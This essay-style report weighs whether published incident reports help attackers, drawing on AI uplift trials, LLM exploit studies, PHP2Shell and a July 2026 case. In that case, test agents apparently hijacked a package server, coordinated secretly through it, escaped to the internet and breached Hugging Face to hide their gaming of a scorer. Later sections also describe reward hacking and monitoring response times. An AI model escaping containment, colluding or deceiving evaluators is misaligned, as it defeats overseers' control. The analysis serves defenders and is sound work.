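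This is the most direct evidence from the trials that a detailed publication could help a beginner, but it is weak. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. The participants in this exercise had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Everyone received the paper, so there is no way to tell how much it helped them. A better trial would give some novices a full incident report and others a version with the technical details removed, with and without AI in each case.

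In planning exercises, good instructions did not reliably lead to good plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 people with little training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. Some had a search engine and others had an unreleased Amazon model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which tool each participant had. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when novices planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan.

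Novices using the model produced materially better plans than people with a search engine only in the radiological field, and the biological plans improved least. The experts judged the model's instruction to be of expert quality in 19 to 69 per cent of the AI-assisted plans, depending on the field. Novices in the other three fields therefore received a good deal of expert-level teaching without materially improving their plans. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are only the experts' judgement of what would have worked. Amazon added safeguards before wider release, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

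Britain's AI Security Institute found a larger effect. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The Institute's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which is more worrying than Hong and colleagues' main result. Progress in AI could quickly make the trials' reassuring findings obsolete. That would not necessarily make incident reports more useful, because a novice could ask a sufficiently good model for what a report leaves out.

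### How Anthropic wrote about biological misuse

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. To the company's knowledge, no private company had published evidence before that its platform might have been misused this way. The users in all five cases were working scientists rather than novices. They were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm.

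A beginner could not assemble an experiment from the details in the report. It withholds the institutions, the countries, and the specific biological agents and techniques, though it names the virus or family of viruses in three cases. It also describes in general terms what the researchers wanted to learn and how much Claude helped. In a project on bird flu, safeguards had limited the researcher to some of Anthropic's weakest models, and the help was mainly clerical. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used a newer model, Opus 5, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour.

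The passages about safeguards would be more useful to someone trying to get around them. Anthropic explains that its biological filter is meant to keep novices away from known weapons and that, by design, the filter let two projects on venoms and toxins proceed largely unimpeded. It also describes a platform that sent a competitor's more permissive model requests that Claude would refuse. A trained scientist could make more use of the details about the filter than a beginner could. Copying the platform's method takes no training, but other developers and regulators need to know about it because Anthropic can't stop it alone.

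Anthropic gave more detail about hacking than about biology, including indicators of compromise. Biological viruses have no equivalent to these indicators, and nobody can issue an update that fixes human susceptibility to a virus. Technical detail about biology therefore helps most defenders very little relative to the risk. The report's cases on conventional weapons also involve professionals, including a buyer evading European export controls for Russian customers and a Chinese defence-intelligence writer with a team of three.

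### When a warning supplies the idea

A report with no usable method can still give someone the idea of trying. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own paper poses this risk, which Bostrom calls an "attention hazard", because it announces that AI lets people with little training match experts. They left out operational detail but published anyway, reasoning that concealment would hinder the development of safeguards.

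The best-known example is the al-Qaeda programme that Lewis and colleagues mention. In late 2001 the American reporter Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that al-Qaeda's leaders had used, and he later published some of its contents in The Atlantic. They included an April 1999 memo from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the organisation, to its military chief, Muhammad Atef. Zawahiri wrote that they had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that such weapons were easy to make from readily available materials.

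Zawahiri had found references to books and scientific articles, some half a century old, but he thought the fastest and cheapest way to proceed was to find a specialist. Al-Qaeda approached a Pakistani microbiologist, Rauf Ahmad, who looked for anthrax samples and equipment. It then turned to Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian who had studied in California. The US government's 9/11 Commission found that Sufaat spent several months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar airport. No public evidence shows that the work produced a usable weapon before the American invasion ended it.

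By Zawahiri's account, the warnings supplied the motive to pursue such weapons. The method was already in libraries, but having it was not enough. Removing technical detail from the warnings would have made no difference, because what caught his attention was the claim that the weapons were easy to make. That claim was misleading, and al-Qaeda spent two years discovering how hard the work was. Exaggerated warnings may sometimes waste an attacker's time in this way, but relying on that would be reckless. It is impossible to tell from the memo how often warnings motivate attackers, since it survives only because its owners lost their computer, and people who heard the same warnings and did nothing left no record of it.

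A company publishing incident details can describe what an attacker did and how much effort it took. This informs defenders without advertising the attack as something anyone could do.

### Anthropic's lone operators

Anthropic's September 2026 report has a section headed "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The heading combines the claim that one person can now do the work of a team with the claim that an unskilled person can now do the work of a skilled one. Anthropic's cases support the first claim much better than the second.

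The extortionist described in August 2025 is a good example of the first. His ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for him, wrote malware, and used stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay. He evidently knew something about breaking into networks, since he had given Claude his preferred methods in the file of standing instructions, but he worked alone and had no staff.

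The French-speaking hacktivist mentioned earlier is harder to classify. Working alone and using stolen access keys to pay for the AI, he exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, to take over at least four sites. He also built a search engine for looking up people connected with a political movement and loaded it with tens of millions of rows of stolen data. Anthropic presents this as AI turning a low-level activist into an advanced threat. The AI developed the exploit with him, but the report doesn't establish what he could have done without it. The undergraduates in the Chinese-speaking group are also a doubtful example of people with little technical skill, because they were studying computer engineering and one member of the group had been an intern at a security company.

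The strongest evidence for the second claim comes from outside hacking. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep programming jobs at foreign technology companies under false pretences. They appeared unable to do basic technical work, or even write to colleagues, without Claude. The report's summary says people with few technical skills had also used AI to develop ransomware, which would once have taken years of training. These cases show that some unskilled people can now do skilled work, but not how many others tried and failed.

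Published accounts of earlier incidents played no visible part in these attacks. The hacktivist used a flaw that nobody had documented, so no report could have taught it. The other attacks relied on familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment, which a beginner can easily read about elsewhere or leave to the model. If AI now supplies the technical skill, a beginner still needs a reason to attack and a way to make a guarded model cooperate. An incident report can provide the reason by describing how easy the attack was, and the way by printing the prompt.

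## How AI tools change who can use a published report

Fussell and Miessler disagreed about which of two effects of AI tools is larger. The tools can turn a published description into code, which makes attackers more able to use it. They can also find flaws without any description, which increases the share of published details that attackers already know. Other researchers have measured parts of both effects.

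### Rebuilding malware from a blog post

In 2025 Flores and colleagues tested the first effect on a detailed analysis published by their employer, the security company Trend Micro. The analysis covered the tools of Earth Alux, a group that spies on organisations in Asia and Latin America. The researchers gave it to Claude Opus 4 through a programming assistant and asked for something similar. The model wrote code that imitated the group's first-stage back door, including how it communicates and stays installed, first in Python and then, at the researchers' request, in C. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, because anyone can download models without them.

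The copy resembled the original in the features the blog post had described, but it wasn't finished malware. Flores and colleagues concluded that most such copies still need a person with some skill to make them work. Robert McArdle, who directs this research at Trend Micro, said in ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* that the code needed just "a little bit of tweaking", but tweaks that seem small to a director of threat research may be far too hard for a beginner. McArdle thinks AI raises each attacker's ability by about one level, so a novice gets passable malware and a skilled programmer gets a quicker start on something advanced.

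The researchers don't report asking the same model for a back door without showing it the blog post, so the experiment can't separate what the post contributed from what the model could have written anyway. A beginner who only wants a working back door has little reason to care whether it looks like Earth Alux's.

Someone who wants to frame Earth Alux needs the particular features that investigators associate with the group, and for most people the only source of those is a published analysis. Flores and colleagues warn that malware could become easier to copy and attacks harder to attribute. *Vibe malware*, published by the German technology site heise, concluded that the method appeals less to newcomers than to groups trying to mislead investigators. That fits the results, because an established group has the skill to finish the code, and a copy that is faithful in every published detail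 is most useful to a forger. Suspected North Korean hackers have already planted Russian text in their malware by hand. Flores and colleagues expect such forgeries to fool only analysts who rely on technical traces alone, without considering the attacker's choice of victims and goals.

They still want companies to publish, but they suggest that publishers first test what a model can build from a draft. An AI company is unusually well placed to do this because it can run its own models with the safeguards off. It could give a model the draft with and without a paragraph it is unsure about publishing, then compare the results. Trend Micro's experiment lacked a comparison of this kind.

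### From a description to a working exploit

The vagueness of notices about software flaws used to give defenders some protection. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), the notices gave attackers too little detail to work from, so many attacks began only after a researcher released working code.

Fang, Bindu and colleagues showed in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) that a model could fill in the detail missing from a published description. They collected 15 known flaws, 14 of them from the CVE list, the standard public catalogue. Given the catalogue's description, an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87 per cent) at least once in five attempts, while nine other models exploited none. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited only one (7 per cent).

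The description helped GPT-4 exploit the flaws as well as find them. Without it, GPT-4 still identified five of the 15 correctly but could exploit only one of those five. The 87 per cent figure is generous, because only 40 per cent of individual attempts succeeded and the agent could search the web, where it may have found more than the description. Even so, a person using GPT-4 in 2024 could exploit many flaws with a published description but almost none without one, and withholding descriptions works best when attackers depend on them this heavily.

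Later systems have confirmed the first half of that result on far more flaws. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) describes one that works from catalogue descriptions. Tested on 617 flaws in two collections, it produced working exploits for 82.9 per cent of one collection and 54.3 per cent of the other. It performed well with several underlying models, so one model developer's safeguards would not be enough to stop someone from building such a system.

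The second half no longer holds in the same way. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested three current agents, with safeguards off, on 100 real flaws from 53 widely used programs. Each agent received compiled versions of a program from before and after the fix, which it could compare to see what had changed, but no source code or description. The researchers counted a flaw as recovered if the agent produced an input that triggered it, and as exploited if the agent used the program to read a secret file on a victim machine.

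| Agent | Flaws recovered | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 |

On 50 of these tasks, Wijayadi and colleagues compared runs with and without a description of the flaw. Codex exploited 12 without it and 10 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kimi, the weakest agent, recovered three more flaws with the description than without it, and achieved its only exploit with the description. A description may still help a weaker tool, as it helps a weaker attacker, but three tasks out of 50 is very weak evidence.

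It would be wrong to conclude that the best agents now need no help. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 without a description had nothing to guide it to the flaw. In CyberBinGym the agents had the fixed program, which gives much of the same guidance. When Wijayadi and colleagues took it away on 20 tasks, the number of flaws that Codex recovered fell from 18 to 11 and the number it exploited fell from five to two. So the gap that Fang and colleagues found has closed for a strong agent that has the update. Between having some information and having none, a gap remains, though five against two is much narrower than 13 against one. (The comparison is loose, since Fang and colleagues used mostly website flaws and CyberBinGym uses memory errors in compiled programs, which are harder to exploit.)

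For a company writing up an incident, AI tools make the release of the fix more important than the wording of the description. Once a product's maker has shipped an update, a vague description of the flaw does little to protect customers who haven't installed it from an attacker with a strong agent. With open-source software, the attacker may not have to wait for the announcement. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 catalogued flaws with fixes on GitHub. For 97.1 per cent of them, developers had committed the fix before the catalogue entry appeared, with a median gap of 18 days.

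An agent's exploits are still unreliable. When Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited with standard protections switched on, Codex succeeded against only two. But even including failed attempts, Codex's 20 successes in the main test cost only about $140 each, at $28 a task. Allodi and colleagues attributed attackers' attachment to old exploits to the cost of building new ones. If a new exploit cost a few hundred dollars, including the extra work of adapting it to real targets, attackers would have much less reason to delay building one.

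An attacker can't discover a company's blind spots, such as an alert nobody read, by comparing a software update with the previous version, so the attacker still depends on the company's description of them.

### Finding flaws with no lead at all

Evidence from Project Glasswing suggests that AI tools can find software flaws without a published lead. Given only a short instruction and access to a program, Claude Mythos Preview can look for flaws and return a report with a working exploit. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, firms with access to the model more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. Attackers with an equivalent model could also find many flaws that nobody had described.

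The study found little sign that they had one. The share of the favoured firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 per cent. Much of that fall is arithmetic rather than a setback for attackers, since the share would drop to 0.7 per cent if disclosures doubled and the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. The unchanged number of exploited flaws is better evidence.

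On a test of exploit-writing that the study cites, Mythos scored 57.2, well above the 38.1 and 40.7 scored by the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the time. Independent researchers who sell flaws to software makers had no access to Mythos, and they shifted to other firms' products. Those who had worked only on the favoured firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other firms' products. Attackers may shift in the same way. If they do, the already-known share will rise unevenly, starting with software that defenders haven't yet searched with a strong model of their own.

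### React2Shell and PHP2Shell

Two emergencies less than a year apart show how these abilities work outside a laboratory. In December 2025, a researcher's exploit code for React2Shell, a critical flaw in a popular toolkit for building websites, became public. Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 says in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* that attackers targeted more than 50 organisations within hours, leaving them no time to install the fix or prepare.

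McKee nevertheless favours publishing such code. He argues that well-resourced attackers would have written their own, and that defenders can give published code to an AI model and get detection rules within seconds. But those rules help only organisations that install them just as fast.

The PHP2Shell flaws looked worse because they let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and they were in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that details leaked a day before the planned announcement. The developers released fixes the next day, 21 October 2026. Until then, the official advice was to take websites offline, according to Deniz (2026) in *php2shell*.

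By the morning of 26 October, one group of decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins to his own decoys, which he had set up to make the attack easy. But nobody had reported a mass exploitation event, and the security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn an earlier statement that linked PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency.

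The main reason seems to be that the flaws were hard to exploit reliably. In *I want my Wednesday back*, Luitjes (2026), a freelance developer, tries to explain the quiet. He points out that an attacker must know exactly which build of the software a server runs and get a series of requests to the same one of its many processes, which is difficult on a busy site. Guessing every combination could take days and would be so noisy that the site's owner would probably notice. Luitjes says he is not an exploit specialist, but events over the following week supported his explanation.

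Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because some people overcame it. The security firm Trail of Bits had an exploit that it didn't release. Its chief executive called the exploit "production-grade" and said it worked against ordinary server configurations. Sanabria, a security commentator, wrote in late October that none of the public exploits appeared to work and that another firm, Calif, was also holding back a working one. He slightly overstated the first point, since Deniz mentions that someone broke into a baited server in about 19 hours and then published his code. But that server had been prepared for the purpose, and code that works on millions of unfamiliar servers is much harder to write.

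The React2Shell attackers had working code, while most of the people attacking PHP had a description, the fix, some fragile code and AI tools. SC Media UK quotes Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr describing "the entire industry throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell" for nearly a week. If a description and a good model were enough to produce a dependable exploit for every flaw, somebody should have released one or used it widely in that time. In CyberBinGym, agents likewise recovered most flaws but exploited few. The distinction between a technique and a working artefact therefore still matters when attackers have AI tools, at least for difficult flaws.

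Two events aren't enough to show how much each factor contributed. The PHP warning was also extremely prominent, and many operators reacted at once. Deniz upgraded more than 300 websites within a day. Irei (2026) was still asking on 3 December, in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of known attacks can't answer that alone, because a fast response would also have produced it. Although nobody should wish for it, the clearest test would have been for Trail of Bits to publish its exploit.

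News after 26 October is less reassuring. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a suspected China-linked attacker took full control of 25 servers with an exploit chain built with AI assistance. The targets seem to have been Palo Alto Networks firewalls running outdated software, according to *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026). On 30 October, Arghire (2026) wrote in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that no WordPress site had been compromised. Luitjes's account suggests that firewalls would be compromised first because devices of one model tend to run identical software, which leaves the attacker far fewer builds to guess, and because their control pages get little traffic. The attacker who used AI to get past the difficulty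 was apparently a capable group that chose its target well, and there is no sign that AI did the same for beginners.

The second effect may also have occurred here. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out. That was about three days before the leak, so at least one attacker didn't need it. Irei describes PHP2Shell as discovered with AI, and an attacker could have found it the same way. The attempt may equally have come from someone who heard about the flaws privately while the developers were preparing the fix.

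### The count for beginners, reworked

In the original illustration, 2,000 individuals with little skill read a report, and publication helped 16 of them. If AI tools raise capacity to apply from 0.01 to 0.2, publication helps 320 (2,000 × 0.2 × 0.8). If the tools also raise the already-known share from 0.2 to 0.9, it helps 40 (2,000 × 0.2 × 0.1). These figures, like the original ones, are invented.

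The number of beginners helped is still two and a half times the starting figure, even though nine in ten now know the technique without the report. The two effects would cancel out if the already-known share reached 0.96. Beginners' capacity to apply starts very low, so AI can raise it far more than it can for criminal groups. If AI raises both capacity to apply and the already-known share to 0.9 for the 300 criminal groups that read the report, the number helped falls from 45 to 27. Under these assumptions, AI makes publication less useful to organised criminals and more useful to beginners.

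The timing of the two changes also matters. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that capacity to apply rose first, since GPT-4 could use a description long before any public model could do much without one. If that order holds for beginners, the number helped rises from 16 towards 320 before falling to 40, and a company that publishes during the rise does more harm than either the first or last figure implies. Judging by the novice laboratory trials, the rise will be much smaller for anything that requires work away from a screen.

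The figure of 40 also depends on the earlier assumption that knowing a technique is unrelated to being able to use it. That assumption is especially doubtful with AI, because one tool supplies both the knowledge and the ability to use it. Without the assumption, publication could help anywhere from none to 200 of the 2,000 readers. The number is probably nearer the low end for flaws in public software, which a strong model can find and exploit by itself.

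The estimate of how many attackers read the report may also need revising. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its own AI agents had fetched a public exploit and adapted it during the July tests, so software can now use a published report as well as people. IBM's Fussell says that published techniques end up in the data that companies use to train models, and that people who never saw the original then get the techniques from those models. If these routes raised the share of beginners reached from 2 to 10 per cent, the number reached would rise from 40 to 200. But a beginner who gets a technique from a chatbot should be counted as helped by publication only if the model learned it from a publication. If the model worked it out, he would have had the technique anyway, and he can't tell which happened.

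## What labs, deployers, regulators and the public learn

Attackers are a small minority of the people who read incident reports. The July 2026 incident is a good case for studying what everyone else gains. Several organisations described it at different times and in very different detail, so it is possible to see what each extra piece of information allowed somebody to do.

### Seven weeks of disclosures

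The information came out in six stages. METR and Redwood Research, in the last row of the table, are independent research groups that OpenAI asked to examine its agents' behaviour.

| Date (2026) | Who disclosed | To whom | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI | JFrog | A flaw in Artifactory |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Everyone | A break-in by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Everyone | The agent was OpenAI's |
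| 27–28 July | Hugging Face, JFrog, OpenAI | Everyone | A detailed timeline with code, and the name of the flawed product |
| 5 August | OpenAI | A security conference | How the agents had communicated |
| 26 August | OpenAI; METR with Redwood Research | Everyone | Warnings that OpenAI missed, and the agents' motives |

OpenAI's report of 26 August explains the first stage. In late June, agents taking a hacking test made themselves administrators of OpenAI's copy of Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages. They used it so heavily that it stopped working on 4 July. Staff discovered the takeover on 5 July and reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker, on 6 July. JFrog's public list of flaws included a matching entry three weeks later.

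Coordinated disclosure worked as intended for that flaw, because JFrog learned from the private report what to repair. But OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were reaching the internet through a different weakness in the same product. Other labs could not learn from a private report that their own agents might also try to get out through a package server, and OpenAI did not mention that risk publicly for another two weeks.

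When Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, it didn't know which model had attacked it or whether the attack had affected customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

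OpenAI and Hugging Face realised on 20 July that they were investigating the same incident. After an alert the previous day, OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

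Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had extracted indicators of compromise from its logs, but its notice didn't include any. If that server name was already among them, publishing it could have let OpenAI recognise it four days earlier, before its agents broke further into its own systems on 19 July. A private call to OpenAI would have worked equally well, without publicly accusing a customer on the basis of a server name.

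OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. Hugging Face published a timeline of 23 printed pages on 27 July, and OpenAI published an update of seven bullet points the next day. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noted that Hugging Face had not named the package server, which OpenAI then identified as Artifactory. Hugging Face also had to amend its account to make clear that the agents had not hacked Modal, a company that rents out computing power. A Modal customer had left a program open to anyone, and the agents had used it as a base.

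The extra detail changed what defenders needed to look for. The notice of 16 July said the attacker's dataset had exploited two ways of running code. Elastic, which sells security software, used the timeline in its guidance on detecting such attacks. The guidance explains that the first step only made Hugging Face's server disclose its own files, including secrets. By OpenAI's account, the agents didn't run a command on the server until more than 11 hours later. A company that relied on the 16 July notice might have searched its logs for unfamiliar programs and missed a server disclosing secrets.

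Some of the detail was useful to defenders but nearly worthless to attackers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions on each day. The agents took 7,677 of their about 17,600 actions on Saturday 11 July. A security manager can use that figure to argue for weekend staff, whereas intruders already know that weekends are a good time to attack.

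OpenAI staff then disclosed at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August that the agents had used Artifactory as a message board, and showed some of the messages. According to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), the chain of events took 3 million hours of processor time. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to $6 million, more than half of what RAND allows for a standard operation by a leading state service. Few criminals could afford to repeat the discovery, but copying the techniques costs very little once someone has described them.

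### Code, prompts and motives

OpenAI's final report is 37 pages long and contains no code, as Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It quotes a short message in which an agent asked for a missing file, but omits the more alarming messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's timeline is a few pages shorter and includes specific lines of code. OpenAI's report still describes several of the attacks in enough detail that a skilled programmer with a good AI model could probably rebuild them. The risk was lower because JFrog had already published fixes for the main Artifactory flaws and Hugging Face had fixed its own.

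OpenAI also left out the prompt it gave the agents. This protects very little, because attackers can simply tell their own agents to attack, but it deprives other labs of useful information. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in its products. The instructions therefore seem to matter a great deal, and other labs would need to compare their prompts with OpenAI's to know whether their own tests are safer.

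METR and Redwood Research had better access than the public. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July, including the agents' written reasoning. According to Forlini, their 91-page analysis identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce an answer to any task without solving it properly, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could stop it from detecting this. This differs from the usual explanation, that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's report mentions attempts to trick the scorer, but still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

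A lab that accepts OpenAI's version might respond by hiding its answers more carefully, which would do little about agents that already have answers and are trying to conceal how they got them. This is the clearest case in the affair of outsiders adding something important, and they needed the transcripts to do it. The finding can be published in a paragraph without giving a human intruder anything useful.

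### What other labs can use

Much of OpenAI's report is advice on running tests. ExploitGym, the hacking test involved, has 898 tasks. No model had solved 198 of them, and the test's creators had suspected that some of those were impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Other labs can check their own tests for impossible tasks, or limit how long agents work on a task.

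OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received full credit, which made the model more likely to do something similar. Such cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Any lab that trains models by rewarding results can look for the same pattern.

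The most useful passages describe mistakes by people. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using the message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. The staff on duty traced this to a hacking test and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. When investigators found the takeover of Artifactory on 5 July, the incident response leaders did not grasp how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* focused on these missed signals.

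The staff's mistake is understandable. Hacking looks normal in a hacking test, so they had to judge whether the agents were hacking the wrong target. Other labs run such tests and face the same difficulty, and an account of an actual wrong decision helps them more than a general instruction to be vigilant.

An intruder can read about those mistakes too, but a blind spot is much less useful to him once the company has fixed it, and OpenAI had removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and expanded its monitoring before it published. Its description of its new process for handling alerts is more sensitive. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30. Other labs can compare those targets with their own, but an intruder who has taken control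 of an agent also learns that he may have an hour between the monitors flagging its activity and staff pausing it.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which models read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company already knew what to look for when it expanded that system, so this result is a poor guide to how well the system will detect something unfamiliar.

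Whether other labs acted on any of this is harder to establish. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. OpenAI's disclosure could well have prompted them to search their records. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs after the incident and traced the misuse of Artifactory back to 20 April, so a lab that knew what signs to look for could run a similar review.

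Anthropic or Meta might instead have known already, and found it easier to speak once OpenAI had taken the worst of the criticism. It is also possible that several labs' models became capable of this at about the same time, and that the labs would have disclosed their cases anyway. Knowing when each lab discovered its cases would help decide between these explanations. If a model hacked something in the spring and its developer noticed only in August, OpenAI's disclosure probably prompted the search. If the developer noticed at once, the disclosure may have encouraged it to go public but can't have helped it find the problem.

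### Customers who had to install the fix

JFrog protected Artifactory customers on its cloud service without their having to do anything, but customers who run the product themselves had to upgrade. Those self-managed customers accounted for $76.3 million of JFrog's $163.8 million revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or 47 per cent. They are almost the entire reason for telling the public about the flaws, since JFrog could have protected its cloud customers without disclosing them.

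JFrog (2026) discussed the incident with investors on an earnings call on 6 August. An analyst asked what the company had done to make sure self-hosted customers were safe. Shlomi Ben Haim, the chief executive, replied that JFrog had released a fix immediately and told customers to protect themselves, but that the rest was "not in our control". He gave no figure for how many customers had installed the fix.

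Ben Haim also said that OpenAI had kept running its models to check whether Artifactory was secure and "bulletproof", and that the answer was yes. Six days later JFrog published 25 more Artifactory flaws, seven of them rated high severity. Its list of advisories has 43 entries from 27 July to 28 August 2026, compared with nine from the start of 2024 to 27 July 2026. Repairing so many flaws is good news in the long run, but server administrators faced four rounds of upgrades in five weeks.

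The last entry, from 28 August, described the most serious flaw, which let anyone who could reach a server with the default settings become its administrator. The security firm watchTowr, which had set up decoy servers, said attackers began exploiting the flaw on 1 September (The Hacker News, 2026). The attacks came from a few addresses. Some intruders checked that the method worked and left, while a few created accounts that would let them return.

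It would be unfair to blame OpenAI's report for these attacks. The Stack pointed out that the report didn't mention the flaw and that JFrog credited nobody with finding it. The incident may have led attackers to take an interest in Artifactory, but a flaw this easy to exploit in a product that distributes other companies' software would have attracted them anyway. Attackers could also find clues by comparing the versions before and after the fix, and a researcher, Nicolas Krassas, had published sample attack code.

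Attacks on older flaws suggest that many customers were slow to upgrade. *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches* (Smith, 2026) reported on 14 September that attackers were exploiting three Artifactory flaws whose fixes had been available for weeks, and that patching was slow, according to the security firm Wiz. At the end of the month, *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* (Zorz, 2026) described a break-in at an organisation that ran its own server. JFrog's lists of flaws from that summer include both OpenAI's discoveries and other people's, so an Artifactory flaw under attack is not necessarily one that OpenAI's agents found.

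Some organisations had no fix to install. JFrog supports each version of self-hosted Artifactory for 18 months. It released fixes for the critical flaw in all six supported branches on the day of the announcement, but Bissett (2026) found in *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day* that the advisory listed older versions as neither affected nor fixed. An organisation still running one could not tell whether it was vulnerable. It would have to upgrade to be sure, and organisations that are years behind are probably the least able to do that quickly.

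A public warning can therefore protect customers who upgrade while putting the rest at greater risk. By the test given earlier, if the fix works perfectly and there was a 20 per cent chance that the attacker already knew about the flaw, publication does more good than harm only when more than four in five customers upgrade.

But that calculation compares publication with complete secrecy, which is impossible once the maker has shipped a fix that others can reverse-engineer. Attackers will then find out anyway, and a quiet announcement mostly keeps the news from customers who don't read release notes. The best course is to publicize the warning as widely as possible and say exactly how to check for trouble. Krassas did the second part well by listing, alongside his attack code, the log entries that would show whether a server was vulnerable and whether anyone had used the method on it.

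Smaller organisations may also struggle to follow good advice. After commercial models refused to analyse the attack, Hugging Face recommended that defenders prepare a capable model in advance that they can run on their own machines. A commenter under the notice asked whether a much smaller model would do for people without an expensive server. Another replied that four small machines would be enough to run the model Hugging Face had used. The advice is sound, but Hugging Face works with such models every day, and a hospital or a school would need much more help to follow it.

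### What governments did

Cybersecurity agencies handled the software flaws quickly because they have a routine for them. On 31 July the Dutch NCSC's alert *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) ("Vulnerabilities fixed in JFrog Artifactory") listed OpenAI's account of the incident among its references. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) covered the critical flaw on 1 September. The next day, the American agency CISA added that flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies until 5 September to deal with it.

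Even so, the Canadian alert came out on the day watchTowr first saw attacks, and the American deadline fell four days later. A customer who waited for the government to confirm the danger would have been exposed for most of a week. JFrog's announcement gave four days' notice, which was enough only for those who acted on it directly.

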